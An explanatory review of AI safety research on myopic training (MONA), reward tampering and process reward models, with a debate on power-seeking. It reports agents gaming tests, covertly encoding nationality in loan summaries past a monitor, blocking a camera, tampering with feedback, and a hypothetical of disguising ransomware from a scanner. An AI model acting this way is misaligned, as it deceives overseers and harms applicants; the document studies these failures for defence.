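*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses a diagram of this shape, in which an agent's actions can change its reward function between steps. In the paper's gridworld example, the designers want the agent to collect diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards collecting rocks. The agent can correct this mistake by visiting a user, but it can also walk onto tiles that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. An optimal ordinary agent makes both rewarding and then collects both, because its utilities include later rewards, which its actions can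 affect through the reward function.

For a one-step actor, the path exists in the world but doesn't end at the utility that the first action is chosen to maximize. Only θ₁ scores the first action, and the designers fixed θ₁ before the actor chose. The score of a₂ is a utility for the second decision alone. In a similar remedy from the reward-tampering paper, the agent evaluates possible futures with its current reward function and ignores the rewards later versions would assign. A one-step actor scored by the current critic meets this condition automatically.

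The order of events matters, however. Many training systems store experience and score it later. If the designers refit the critic on an episode and then use the new critic to score the actions in that same episode, θ₂ affects the score of a₁ itself:

a₁ → s₁ → s₂ → observed rewards → θ₂ → score of a₁

The path is now complete, so the actor has a control incentive on later states and on what the critic learns from them, even though its discount factor is still 0.

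### Whether one-step training can use the path anyway

An incentive analysis identifies which behaviour would improve performance, but training can produce different behaviour. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve performance, "revealed" if a learner with enough capacity and experience would learn that behaviour more often than chance, and "hidden" if the learner acts as though the incentive weren't there. Setting the discount factor to 0 is supposed to hide every incentive that depends on future reward.

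One test for an incentive to steer the future is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move, which it can't observe. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Constant cooperation earns 0 per round and constant defection earns −0.5, but in any single round defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating. A myopic agent should therefore defect, and simple learners with a discount factor of 0 almost always did.

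Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training, which trains several agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many agents in large populations now cooperated, although each agent's objective still covered only a single round. Agents that had cooperated earlier were receiving the benefits when the outer loop compared results, so it copied them.

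Q-learning, which estimates a value for each move and usually picks the higher one, also failed without an outer loop. In three of five runs with a discount factor of 0, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. The learner tends to repeat its moves, so it mostly sees defection following defection, which earns −0.5, and cooperation following cooperation, which earns 0. Its estimates therefore mix the effect of the current move with that of the previous one. These estimates act as a critic with no foresight, but their errors still sustained behaviour that is rewarded only later.

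These agents are tiny, and Krueger and colleagues designed the game so that agents could easily pursue an incentive once it was revealed. Still, both failures could affect an actor whose critic keeps learning from the actor's behaviour. A developer who trains twenty one-step actors and keeps the one with the highest total return is running an outer loop by hand. In a simulated news recommender, the outer loop also made users' interests drift faster and further. The researchers tried to fix this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits another. This greatly reduced cooperation in the dilemma but didn't work in the recommender.

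### Misleading whoever gives approval

Theorem 3.1 leaves the actor with a control incentive on its own approval. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the actor could gain by making a human rater believe an action will turn out well. It could also interfere with the equipment that delivers the rating.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) measures the second possibility in a simulated 3D world. An agent collects apples, and the distance between two movable blocks encodes the numerical feedback it receives. The agent can change this feedback by pushing or throwing the blocks. The approval comes from what amounts to a frozen critic, a value network trained beforehand in a version of the task with secure rewards.

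| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| One-step approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| One-step approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

The agents with one-step approval behaved as the path test would suggest. They collected apples until they came across a block, threw it to get a high reading, and went back to the apples. They tampered when an opportunity lay on their route, but didn't go out of their way to create new ones.

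Decoupled approval removes part of the remaining incentive. The system draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and requests approval for the other. If throwing a block adds 50 to the feedback, the system credits the extra 50 to an action drawn independently of the throw. Over many steps the extra feedback cancels out, as a baseline does. This works if tampering raises the feedback for every action equally. It can fail if an action specifically raises its own rating, for instance by persuading the overseer that actions of that kind are good.

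### The experiments with language models

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments, each built to contain a multi-step hack. Two of them used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. In these two, MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards. Both trained each step on its own reward, but ordinary training also used the second step's reward to train the first step. Any difference in the results therefore comes from using the second reward to train the first step, not from MONA having a better-informed overseer.

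In the first task, test-driven development, Gemini wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another language model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but deliberately ignored whether they covered the problem. The code earned a reward for the share of those tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. Because Gemini could already solve such problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it. They trained on 649 problems, set aside 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds.

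Ordinary training achieved higher measured reward than MONA but produced worse code, which did badly on held-out tests that the model hadn't written. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and then writing code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Later, the ordinary agent switched to repeating one test and returning a constant. Farquhar and colleagues think the length penalty probably strengthened the habit of returning the input, since that takes fewer characters than sorting it.

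The second task was to decide on loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model summarized each application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A language-model monitor penalized summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality. The researchers generated the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for that decision and −1 for the other, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

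Across five seeds, MONA reached roughly that ceiling and ordinary training exceeded it, although the monitor penalized almost nothing under either method. Changing only the nationality in each application sharply reduced the ordinary agent's reward but left MONA's about the same. Ordinary training had taught the model to pass information about nationality through the wording of the summary, in a way the monitor didn't detect.

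In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still conveyed it covertly, so the monitor didn't cause the concealment. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, and that this reluctance shaped which strategies it tried.

Another check suggests that the "multi-step" hack at first needed little coordination between the steps. The researchers gave the summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and let it make the decisions. Early in ordinary training, this copy did almost as well as the trained agent, so the summaries were influencing a model that had not learned any special way to interpret them. The trained agent became much better at using its own summaries only later. But even the early hack depended on reward from the decision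 reaching the summary. MONA blocks that reward, so it prevented both the early and later versions of the hack.

In another environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, but eventually went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Since the agents hadn't learned the hack under ordinary training, the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents it.

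### Longer horizons and noisier foresight

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is the gridworld with two boxes and a camera. It tests longer plans, with up to 50 steps on a four-by-four grid. The one-step actor's success is less surprising because the approval comes from an honest policy's values, so it already contains a lot of information about the right answer.

The more informative experiment varied the horizon, which is the number of future steps the optimization takes into account. With the approval unchanged, camera-blocking became more common as the researchers extended the horizon from one step towards the full episode. A neural-network version, trained ten times with each method, showed the same difference between one-step and full-episode optimization. In the released data that Heath examined, the agent hacked in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and behaved as intended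 in only 7.7%, while under MONA it never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

Farquhar and colleagues also added random noise to the approval to imitate a less reliable overseer. With more noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. But even at high noise levels, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. Without any approval, the agent again needed a longer horizon to be useful, but it avoided hacking better than it did with very noisy approval.

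The longest safe horizon depends on the length of the hack. In a modified version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, and the more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Designers of a real system wouldn't know the length of the shortest hack, so they would have to guess cautiously.

A longer horizon also weakens the theorem's separation. Suppose each action is optimized for the next two rewards. The first action isn't trained on the third reward, but the second action is, and the second action influences the second reward, which the first action is trained on. Rewards beyond the horizon can therefore affect the first action indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be more benign than optimizing directly over the whole episode, but they find its effects hard to predict.

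An agent might avoid a hack only because it never tries it, so the researchers also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. In all three runs, training removed the hack and taught the intended behaviour. This fits the explanation that MONA stops rewarding the hack, since a failure to discover the hack can't explain why these agents stopped using it.

### Accidental hacks and oversized steps

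Farquhar and colleagues don't claim a guarantee against multi-step hacks, since even a perfectly optimized myopic actor can carry one out by accident. This can happen in ordinary circumstances. The apple-collecting agents' legitimate route led past a block, and throwing it brought an immediate reward. Uesato and colleagues conclude that one-step approval may be enough when every opportunity to tamper is far from the route a good policy takes. How far away those opportunities are depends on the task.

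MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, so its protection depends on how much designers let the actor do in one step. A single keystroke can do little harm, but an overseer will struggle to judge its long-run usefulness. If an action is "run this company's advertising for a month", the actor can carry out an entire deceptive plan within one step, and the theorem offers no protection because the whole plan lies between aᵢ and sᵢ. Uesato and colleagues raise the same concern about high-level instructions that set off long sequences of smaller actions.

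Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and safely below the size at which a single step could cause unacceptable harm. This may still allow long steps for a system of limited ability. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the limit could be severe for a strongly superhuman system, and that nobody knows in advance what it is.

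## What changes when the critic learns from outcomes?

An overseer who approves actions before seeing their consequences will often be wrong. Adjusting the approval after seeing how actions turned out could reduce these errors, but Theorem 3.1 holds only if later events do not influence the approval. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe, which differ mainly in how much the approval depends on outcomes. They expect more dependence to raise the measured reward, partly through hacks, and to produce strategies that people find harder to understand.

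### Six ways to construct approval

The loan task can illustrate all six. The actor summarizes an application and receives approval for the summary, and a decision is then made from the summary alone. The hack is to word the summary so that it reveals the applicant's nationality, which perfectly predicts the rewarded decision.

In the safest construction, the overseer imagines taking over the task and approves the summary if it would help finish it. The actor can get reward only for steps that the overseer could use. This restriction rules out most hacks, but it also rules out every good plan that the overseer couldn't carry out.

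Judging a plan is usually easier than devising and executing one, so the overseer can predict how useful a step will be if the actor itself continues, without seeing what the actor goes on to do. The actor can then earn approval for a step towards something the overseer couldn't do, provided the overseer can see why the step helps. Farquhar and colleagues expect this kind of prediction to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments with language models.

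To allow still more strategies, the overseer can pass the question to a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on the result. The actor can then earn reward for anything the forecaster foresees, whether or not the overseer understands it. Traders who spot the hint about nationality will expect a well-rewarded decision and bid the price up, because they profit from predicting the measured reward, which the hack raises. The overseer converts the high price into high approval and so unknowingly rewards the hack before anyone has observed an outcome. A reader of Farquhar and colleagues' blog post presenting MONA similarly objected that traders might correctly guess that a step leads to whatever counts as a good result without knowing how.

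The next construction replaces prediction with measurement. The overseer finishes the episode, in an accurate simulator or the real environment, and bases the approval on the reward. The overseer also does the remaining work in the safest construction, but the approval there rests on a forecast, which leaves out any influence that the overseer doesn't notice. Actually finishing the episode includes that influence. For example, an overseer who would never knowingly consider nationality may still turn down more applicants whose summaries sound gloomy. The actor can therefore earn reward for nudging the overseer into completing a hack, though it still gains nothing from hacks that the overseer is very unlikely to complete.

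If the AI finishes the simulated episode in the overseer's place, that last protection disappears as well. The reward for a summary now depends on how well the AI can use it later, even if it is written in a private code. The incentives are about the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning if the simulator is perfect, but if it is imperfect, the actor at least gains nothing from hacks that exploit features the simulator lacks.

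At the far end of the list, the overseer lets the real episode run, observes the final reward and does the same calculation as ordinary reinforcement learning. The actor's discount factor is still 0, but the next score it receives is the full return. It can be rewarded for everything an ordinary agent can, so MONA no longer has any benefit.

The rule against outcomes doesn't cover the immediate result of an action. In the discussion of the blog post, Rohin Shah, the MONA paper's senior author, recommended that the overseer of a computer-using agent see what each action directly leads to, such as the page that opens after a click. He thought this was safe and would prevent a lot of silly mistakes. It also fits the theorem, which allows the actor to have an incentive on the first state after its action.

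### The frozen model that completed the hack

Farquhar and colleagues tested approval by play-through in the loan task. They replaced the language model that rated each summary with a frozen model that read the summary and decided on the loan. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. They still trained the actor on one step at a time.

The actor quickly learned to influence the frozen model that makes the decision, even though this setup looks safer than ordinary training. The frozen model never learns, so the actor can't develop a code together with its later self. But the actor still conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model responded to the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the decisions changed too.

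Two summaries from ordinary training show what such a signal can look like. In the task's data, the rewarded decision is always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The summaries describe two women who differ only in nationality, both teachers with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The agent mentioned "a very low debt-to-income ratio" for the Welsh woman but warned that the English woman had "very little disposable income". In other cases, it made an application sound weak by dwelling on missing information, such as the applicant's credit history.

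An example with invented numbers shows why one-step training is enough to learn this. Suppose the frozen model accepts 60% of applicants after a neutral summary, 80% after a warm one and 30% after a gloomy one. The reward is 1 if the model makes the rewarded decision and −1 otherwise.

| Applicant | Neutral summary | Slanted summary |
|---|---|---|
| Welsh (accepting earns 1) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Warm: 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
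| English (rejecting earns 1) | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | Gloomy: 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 |

The slanted summaries average 0.5, more than the 0.4 that the best nationality-blind agent could earn. Training makes the higher-scoring tone more likely for each kind of applicant, and the score already includes the tone's effect on the decision, so the actor doesn't have to plan the decision or even represent it. In the causal diagram, a path now leads from the summary through the later decision to the summary's own approval.

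The approval in the camera gridworld was also the value of a fixed policy, but no hacking appeared there, because that policy and the loan model respond differently to what the actor has prepared. The honest gridworld policy delivers a single box even when something blocks the camera, so the actor gains nothing by blocking it. The frozen loan model isn't trying to discriminate, but it rejects more often when the summary is gloomy, so the actor gains by slanting the summary. Freezing the critic's policy therefore protects against a hack only if that policy would not complete it, deliberately or not, from any state the actor can bring about. This condition is easy to verify on a four-by-four grid but very hard to verify for a language model reading free text.

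It is debatable whether this was a multi-step hack, which needs both a slanted summary and a decision that follows the slant, because only the summary-writer learned anything. Farquhar and colleagues describe the multi-step hack as re-emerging here, but elsewhere in the paper they describe a similar early hack under ordinary training as closer to a single-step hack, because it exploits habits the decision-maker already had. Either way, the actor didn't learn the hack when its approval came from a rater that never saw a decision.

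In the loan task, neither of MONA's two parts alone stopped the actor from using nationality. The actor used it when training was one-step but approval came from outcomes, and also when a rater judged the summaries but training was ordinary.

A contributor to MONA had already proposed rewarding a model through another model's continuation. *5 ways to improve CoT faithfulness* calls this "incremental steering" and presents it as a way to make a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, more trustworthy. A stronger model writes a step, a weaker model continues, and the stronger model is rewarded for the weaker one's result. In the discussion under the MONA post, the contributor pointed out that this ties the reward to real results but may allow the stronger model to manipulate the weaker one into a multi-step hack. Another participant replied that the weaker model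 would have to reject bad subgoals very reliably, or the stronger model would partly optimize for steering it towards them.

### Step scores derived from final answers

Developers of language models often build critics in much the same way, mainly for mathematics. An outcome reward model scores a finished solution, while a process reward model scores every step. Early process reward models learned from steps that people marked by hand, which is expensive for difficult problems.

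Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, automated the marking. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure this, they gave each partial solution to a "completer", another language model, which finished it eight times. A soft label is the share of completions that reach the correct answer:

y = (number of correct completions) / N

A hard label is 1 if at least one completion is correct, and 0 otherwise. If three of eight completions are correct, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. The researchers used hard labels because they fit more easily into standard language-model training. They labelled the steps of about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 solutions to competition problems.

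The soft label estimates a state value, V_π(s), where π is the completer and the reward is 1 for a correct answer. A process reward model trained on such labels is therefore an outcome-trained critic, despite its name. When Wang and colleagues used its scores as rewards for a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on the grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the competition problems. With rewards from an outcome reward model, accuracy reached 81.8% and 31.3%, respectively.

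Farquhar and colleagues list this method among those MONA excludes. The completer plays the same role as the frozen loan model, and a step scores well if it leads the completer to the rewarded answer, regardless of why it does so. This is mostly harmless in mathematics, because the designers want the correct answer. In the loan task, the same method would give high labels to slanted summaries.

Unlike a play-through, a trained process reward model scores a new step without finishing the episode, so the consequences of that step can't affect its score, and Theorem 3.1 formally applies. But the model has already learned from many thousands of completions which kinds of steps lead to high reward. If slanted summaries did, it will rate a new slanted summary highly. MONA's rule against outcome-based step scores is therefore stricter than the theorem requires, but it is needed to keep such hacks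 out of the score.

The labels can also be wrong about individual steps. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) observes that a completer may repair a faulty step and still reach the correct answer, so the faulty step counts as good. The paper instead divides the completer's success rate after the step by its success rate on the bare problem. If the completer solves a problem 60% of the time unaided but only 30% of the time after a certain step, the ratio is 0.5, while the hard label would probably still be 1.

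Newer work mostly keeps the definition but changes the estimation method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the reward for a step as the probability that the partial solution leads to a correct final answer. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a variant, the process advantage verifier, that combines the current policy's success rate with the progress the latest step brings for a separate reference policy. A private code between the actor's own steps wouldn't help the reference policy, so the progress term wouldn't reward it. A slanted tone that sways most readers could still raise both terms.

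Repeated completions require returning to the same situation, which often isn't possible. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) makes this point about robots, which can't be put back in the same state at will. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) makes it about software agents, which may do things that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Instead of repeating completions, the second paper compares an agent trained by reinforcement learning with its reference policy, typically the model before that training. Training on rewards makes actions with good results more likely, so the change in an action's probability can be used to estimate its advantage.

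The paper uses these scores to choose among an agent's attempts, gauge uncertainty and locate failures, and reports that they work better than pre-trained reward models. If the scores were used as approval for a myopic actor, the steps of any hack that the trained agent had picked up would tend to score well, because training would have made them more probable. Through the scores, the myopic actor would learn foresight that came from the agent's ordinary long-horizon training.

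*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no completions, because they take a lot of compute and their results can fail to reflect whether a step is correct. A model reads a solution, reasons about it, marks each step, and predicts whether the final answer is correct. Its reward depends only on that prediction. Marking the steps carefully should help with the prediction, so training should improve both. With 3,200 labelled solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, which was better than every trained process reward model in the comparison.

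This judge learns from outcomes but must reason before giving a verdict, which makes it more like an experienced human overseer. In mathematics, checking the steps is a good way to predict whether the answer is correct. But if a hack can raise the measured outcome, spotting the hack is also a good way to predict that outcome. Like the traders in the prediction market, the judge is rewarded for predicting the measurement correctly, and that reward doesn't teach it to mark the hack as a fault.

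### Learned approval in the camera gridworld

Heath tried to measure how learned approval affects MONA's safety, using the gridworld with the camera and two boxes. He compared five approval mechanisms: the exact values of the honest policy, those values with added noise, a deliberately misspecified version, a learned classifier, and a classifier with calibrated probabilities. He varied the optimization horizon between one and four steps and the classifiers' training data between 512 and 2,048 examples.

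The learned version uses two simple classifiers that take the time step, state and action as input. One predicts the probability that the episode will show the intended behaviour, and the other predicts the probability that it will end in a hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second.

None of the learned versions led to substantial hacking. In the best run, the agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 11.9% of cases, against 99.9% for MONA with exact approval. In the other 88% or so, it did neither. Its average true return was −0.363. Each step subtracts 0.01 and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so an agent that achieves nothing gets −0.5. The average is consistent with an agent that mostly wandered until the episode ended.

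The absence of hacking is weak evidence because the agent seldom delivered even one box, and blocking the camera and then delivering both takes more skill. Heath makes the same point and suggests that the classifiers may have been too poor to teach any coherent behaviour, good or bad.

Training was also very short, at 768 to 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original experiments. Assuming that each step is one move on the grid, the best run, which lasted 1,536 steps, amounts to about 30 full-length episodes. Longer training might have produced competent honest behaviour or competent hacking. Most configurations ran with only one random seed, so chance could account for much of the difference between them. The figures for ordinary training and exact approval are a poor baseline because they come from the long original runs. A fairer comparison would show how often ordinary training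 discovers the hack within 1,536 steps. If it rarely does, the zero for learned approval is only weak evidence that learned approval prevents the hack.

Longer training also wouldn't remove the need for labels. Heath's classifiers learned from examples marked as intended or hacked, so somebody already had to be able to recognise the hack, and MONA is meant for cases in which nobody can. A critic fitted to the raw reward, which counts boxes, would have learned to assign high value to blocking the camera. Heath lists approval from simulated play-throughs, by the overseer's policy or the AI's own, as future work. Designers wouldn't need to label the hack with these methods, and the danger should be greatest there.

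### Training the evaluator itself

So far, the evaluator has stayed fixed while the actor learned. A reader commenting on the post by Farquhar and colleagues proposed letting the evaluator learn too. A weaker but trusted model would make the decisions, and a stronger, untrusted model would suggest ideas. The stronger model would earn reward only if the weaker one approved its suggestions, while the weaker model would gradually learn which ideas work.

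The first reply called this "pretty fatal". If designers train the weaker model to succeed at the task, it learns to accept whatever the stronger model advises and no longer constrains the stronger model. The reader objected that a weaker model that accepts everything would reward impressive-sounding nonsense as much as ideas that work, so the stronger model would learn nothing from it.

Another participant replied that, with full training, the stronger model would end up suggesting exactly the actions that maximize the task's reward, and the weaker model would carry them out. This answers the objection because a fully trained evaluator can reject nonsense, which fails at the task, and still endorse every hack that succeeds. Its approval then amounts to an estimate of long-run reward, much like the critic's estimate after several rounds of policy iteration. The reader conceded this for an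 evaluator that is powerful enough and judges actions only by reward.

The remaining disagreement was about a small amount of training. The reader argued that a lightly trained evaluator would stay more "human-like" than the model generating the ideas. The system would then adopt ideas that people find brilliant once they see them, and pass over ideas that work for reasons nobody can follow. How much this helps depends on the task:

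- If good ideas are easy to recognise, an untrained evaluator is already sufficient, and plain MONA may do as well as ordinary reinforcement learning.
- If they are hard to recognise but even harder to come up with, some training could make the evaluator much more useful.
- If recognising them is harder than coming up with them, the stronger model's suggestions are of no help with either kind of evaluator.

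The two-state camera example suggests how much training might be safe. The honest critic values the blocked-camera state at 0.8, and full re-estimation on the new actor raises this to 1.9. Blocking the camera scores 0.1 less than that state's value, while delivering one box scores 0.9. The actor therefore stays honest until the value exceeds 1.0, about 18% of the way from 0.8 to 1.9, so smaller updates are harmless in this example.

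The limit depends on how much reward the hack earns. If delivering both boxes earned 10 instead of 2, the blocked-camera state would be worth 9.9 after full re-estimation, and the actor would switch after about 2% of the change. Designers who don't know about the hack can't calculate this figure. The limit applies to the total change, so many small updates can have the same effect as one large update. The limit also applies equally to hacks and good ideas. If the second state were a sound but surprising position, such as the one after AlphaGo's move 37, the evaluator would need just as much training before it recommended going there.

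The case for limited updating thus depends on the evaluator judging plans by more than estimated reward. A language model that has learned to object to fraud might keep marking down fraudulent plans after light training on profits, while becoming better at judging honest ones. That would help against hacks the model recognises as wrong, but less against a slanted loan summary, which looks fine to almost anyone who reads it by itself.

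The participant who had described the result of full training thought light training would leave the evaluator motivated partly by long-term reward and partly by its original values, with no guarantee about the mixture. Those who replied considered such a system safer than a heavily trained one, "but not a lot safer", and treated it as a fallback in case MONA with an untrained evaluator is too weak. If designers know other ways to keep the evaluator human-like, they could perhaps apply them directly to the actor. The reader answered that such methods usually reduce ability somewhat. Applying them only to the evaluator would preserve the full ability of the model that generates ideas.

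An evaluator can also keep learning without being trained on outcomes. In the same discussion, a participant described a scheme for models that reason over many steps. A person sees a problem, an intended solution, the reasoning so far and two possible next steps, and chooses the better step. Two AI debaters point out flaws, such as a step that only rephrases a much earlier one. The person should prefer steps that are easy to follow, even over a correct step that nobody could explain. A judge model learns to imitate the person's choices, and its scores are used to train the approval model.

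The approval model in this scheme improves as the actor does, but it learns from judgements about single steps, not from how episodes end. The scheme can still fail if the debaters mislead the person, or if the reasoning grows so long that the person's choices no longer have much to do with the task. The participant thought it would work for systems that are not yet superhuman and for reasoning of up to about a million tokens (word fragments).

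## Do power-seeking and manipulation return through the critic's scores?

An evaluator that learns from outcomes can come to endorse any hack that earned reward in the past. In 2020, Richard Ngo raised a broader objection that also applies to evaluators that only forecast outcomes. Many AI safety researchers expect far-sighted agents to seek power, such as money, influence or protection from shutdown, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. Ngo argued that a myopic agent can be about as useful as an ordinary one only if its scores reward power-seeking too. Alignment researchers Rohin Shah, Alex Turner, Abram Demski and Evan Hubinger replied, and much of the exchange was about what happens when a score is slightly wrong.

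### Berries and the neighbours' fields

When an ordinary agent sends an email, its overseer can wait for the reply before giving a high or low reward. Training then passes the credit back to the email. A myopic agent's overseer has to decide immediately whether sending the email was a good idea, so to train a useful agent, the overseer must forecast where each action leads. Resources make it easier to reach almost any state the overseer values, and an overseer who forecasts accurately will take this into account. Actions that gain resources will therefore tend to score well, and the agent will learn to take them.

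Ngo gives the example of an agent rewarded for each berry it collects. If the agent is far-sighted, it has reason to acquire land and tools and to avoid shutdown. Ngo then imagined an overseer who approves of an action to the extent that the overseer expects it to lead to more berries. Suppose the agent has ten days. It can pick 10 berries a day, or spend the first day seizing the neighbours' fields and then pick 30 a day for the other nine. The overseer forecasts 100 berries for picking and 270 for seizing, so the one-step agent seizes the fields.

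Ngo accepted that most possible approval functions are harmless, but he expected none of the harmless ones to specify the behaviour people want from a capable agent.

The equivalence between approval and reward can't settle this question, because it holds even for random approvals. Turner concluded that anyone arguing about approval has to consider how the overseer decides what to approve.

### How a forecast can carry manipulation

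Ngo made a similar argument about manipulation. Suppose a myopic agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and no single paragraph is long enough to manipulate anyone. The agent plans a bestseller that also contains pro-AI propaganda. To score the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book and is swayed by the propaganda in that prediction. The overseer then gives the first paragraph a slightly higher score, which reinforces planning manipulative books.

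The overseer could try to forecast only that propaganda will appear, without imagining the text. Ngo replied that the overseer would still have to examine the propaganda to find out whether it helped sell the book. A vaguer forecast would also limit what the agent could learn. For example, to approve of making a particular bolt for a rocket, an overseer may have to foresee that the rocket will need it months later. Ngo thought that engineering usually depends on exact details more than persuasion does, so a forecast good enough to supervise rocket-building would probably be good enough to reproduce the manipulation.

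This argument is weaker if the overseer can judge a step without imagining the rest in detail. For example, an editor may recognise a promising opening paragraph without composing the book. But the loan experiment, which used a frozen model's decisions as approval, confirms that an evaluator that continues the task can be influenced.

Shah had suggested that the overseer could do less forecasting by letting the agent finish and looking at the whole trajectory before approving or disapproving of each action. Ngo answered that this restores the incentive myopia was supposed to remove. If ten actions together trick the overseer into thinking that the eleventh state is wonderful, the overseer will approve of all ten, just as ordinary training would reinforce them by passing back a high reward from the end. Shah agreed that an overseer who is worried about manipulation over a certain number of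 steps shouldn't wait that many steps before judging.

### Small errors and separate judgments

Shah conceded that forecasting is a serious handicap if people can specify the reward correctly, and that myopic training needn't produce an agent that thinks myopically. But he argued that a small error in approval usually can't make a catastrophe the best available outcome, as a small error in a reward can.

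In the berry example, the overseer sees the agent starting to take over the world to get berries and disapproves, so the agent stops. Shah also mentioned a boat-racing game in which an agent earned points for hitting targets along the course and learned to circle through the same targets without finishing the race. A person judging each action wouldn't have approved of the circling.

Farquhar and colleagues later gave a more elaborate example. An agent that earns money with a computer discovers that it can send phishing emails containing ransomware, but a scanner detects the malicious code. If ordinary training penalizes the agent for each detection, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA it has no reason to, because compressed code won't look more useful to the overseer than uncompressed code. The overseer can avoid rewarding this trick without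 having anticipated it.

Ngo objected that a reward function can also penalize unauthorized attempts to gain power, if the overseer is equally able to notice them. Shah answered that people are better at judging actions than at assigning rewards. Most people reject killing one person to give their organs to five others, and he doubted that they reach this judgment by forecasting outcomes and rating them. An overseer who judges actions this way can reject seizing the fields without first estimating how many berries it would yield.

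Ngo expected this to fail for agents that find new strategies, because nobody has existing habits for judging those. He argued that supervising AlphaGo move by move would have set it back by years or decades. Shah hoped that the overseer could be more capable than the agent, for example by using other AI systems as assistants or having them debate each other. They agreed that their main disagreement was whether an overseer can judge actions without estimating their consequences.

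Turner added that a takeover requires many actions, so the overseer would have to approve a dangerous plan through a series of roughly independent judgments. If a plan has five steps and the overseer wrongly approves each with a probability of 10%, independent mistakes would let all five through once in 100,000 attempts. Ngo denied that the mistakes are independent. The overseer judges every step by the same forecast of where things are heading, so a mistake in the forecast affects all five. If the forecast is wrong 10% of the time, the whole plan gets through once in ten attempts.

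Turner also thought Ngo was treating manipulation and power-seeking as the same thing. An agent might flatter its overseer for a higher score without wanting to control anything else. Turner later said he had been thinking about agents that reason myopically, whereas Ngo was talking about training.

By 2025, Shah's side had accepted part of Ngo's case. Farquhar and colleagues write that each step toward a disastrous hack might also look best to people. An agent might also reason about its own goals and take a single action that commits its future selves to pursuing them. Myopic training doesn't reward this, but they consider the concern reasonable and credit Ngo's arguments for it.

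### Demski's test and Hubinger's reply

Demski thought the exchange showed that you often learn little about a system from the label "myopic." Designers could replace ordinary Q-learning by training a one-step agent to imitate a far-sighted Q-learner, and Demski saw no significant difference in the result. He did accept Shah's point that a berry-collecting agent won't earn human approval for building equipment that helps it deceive its judge, while a far-sighted approval-seeker might value the equipment highly. But a one-step agent that imitates this approval-seeker would build the equipment too.

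Demski concluded that a useful definition of myopic training should support Shah's claim, so that small errors in the training signal are unlikely to cause huge errors in outcomes. Whether small errors do cause huge ones depends on how they spread. He imagined an overseer made up of a large tree of people who answer a question by passing parts of it to one another. Random mistakes in the final answers would be tolerable, but not a wrong conclusion about human values that influenced every later answer. He didn't know how to turn this distinction into a definition.

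Hubinger agreed that the two training procedures in Demski's example are equivalent, but argued that the resulting models could still reason differently. For example, if the Q-learner has a habit that earns no reward, a model trying to imitate the Q-learner will copy the habit, while a model trying to get the reward won't.

The difference mattered to Hubinger because he favored training a model to copy the answers of an overseer who has AI assistance. The overseer never judges the consequences of the model's answer, so training favors a manipulative answer only if the overseer would have given it. Ngo called this a reasonable exception, though he didn't expect the method to be competitive. He also asked why training would favor a model that works out how the overseer would pursue a goal over one that pursues the goal directly. Shah suspected that this question was the real disagreement. Shah,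 Ngo and Demski thought that myopic reasoning would be valuable but doubted that myopic training would produce it.

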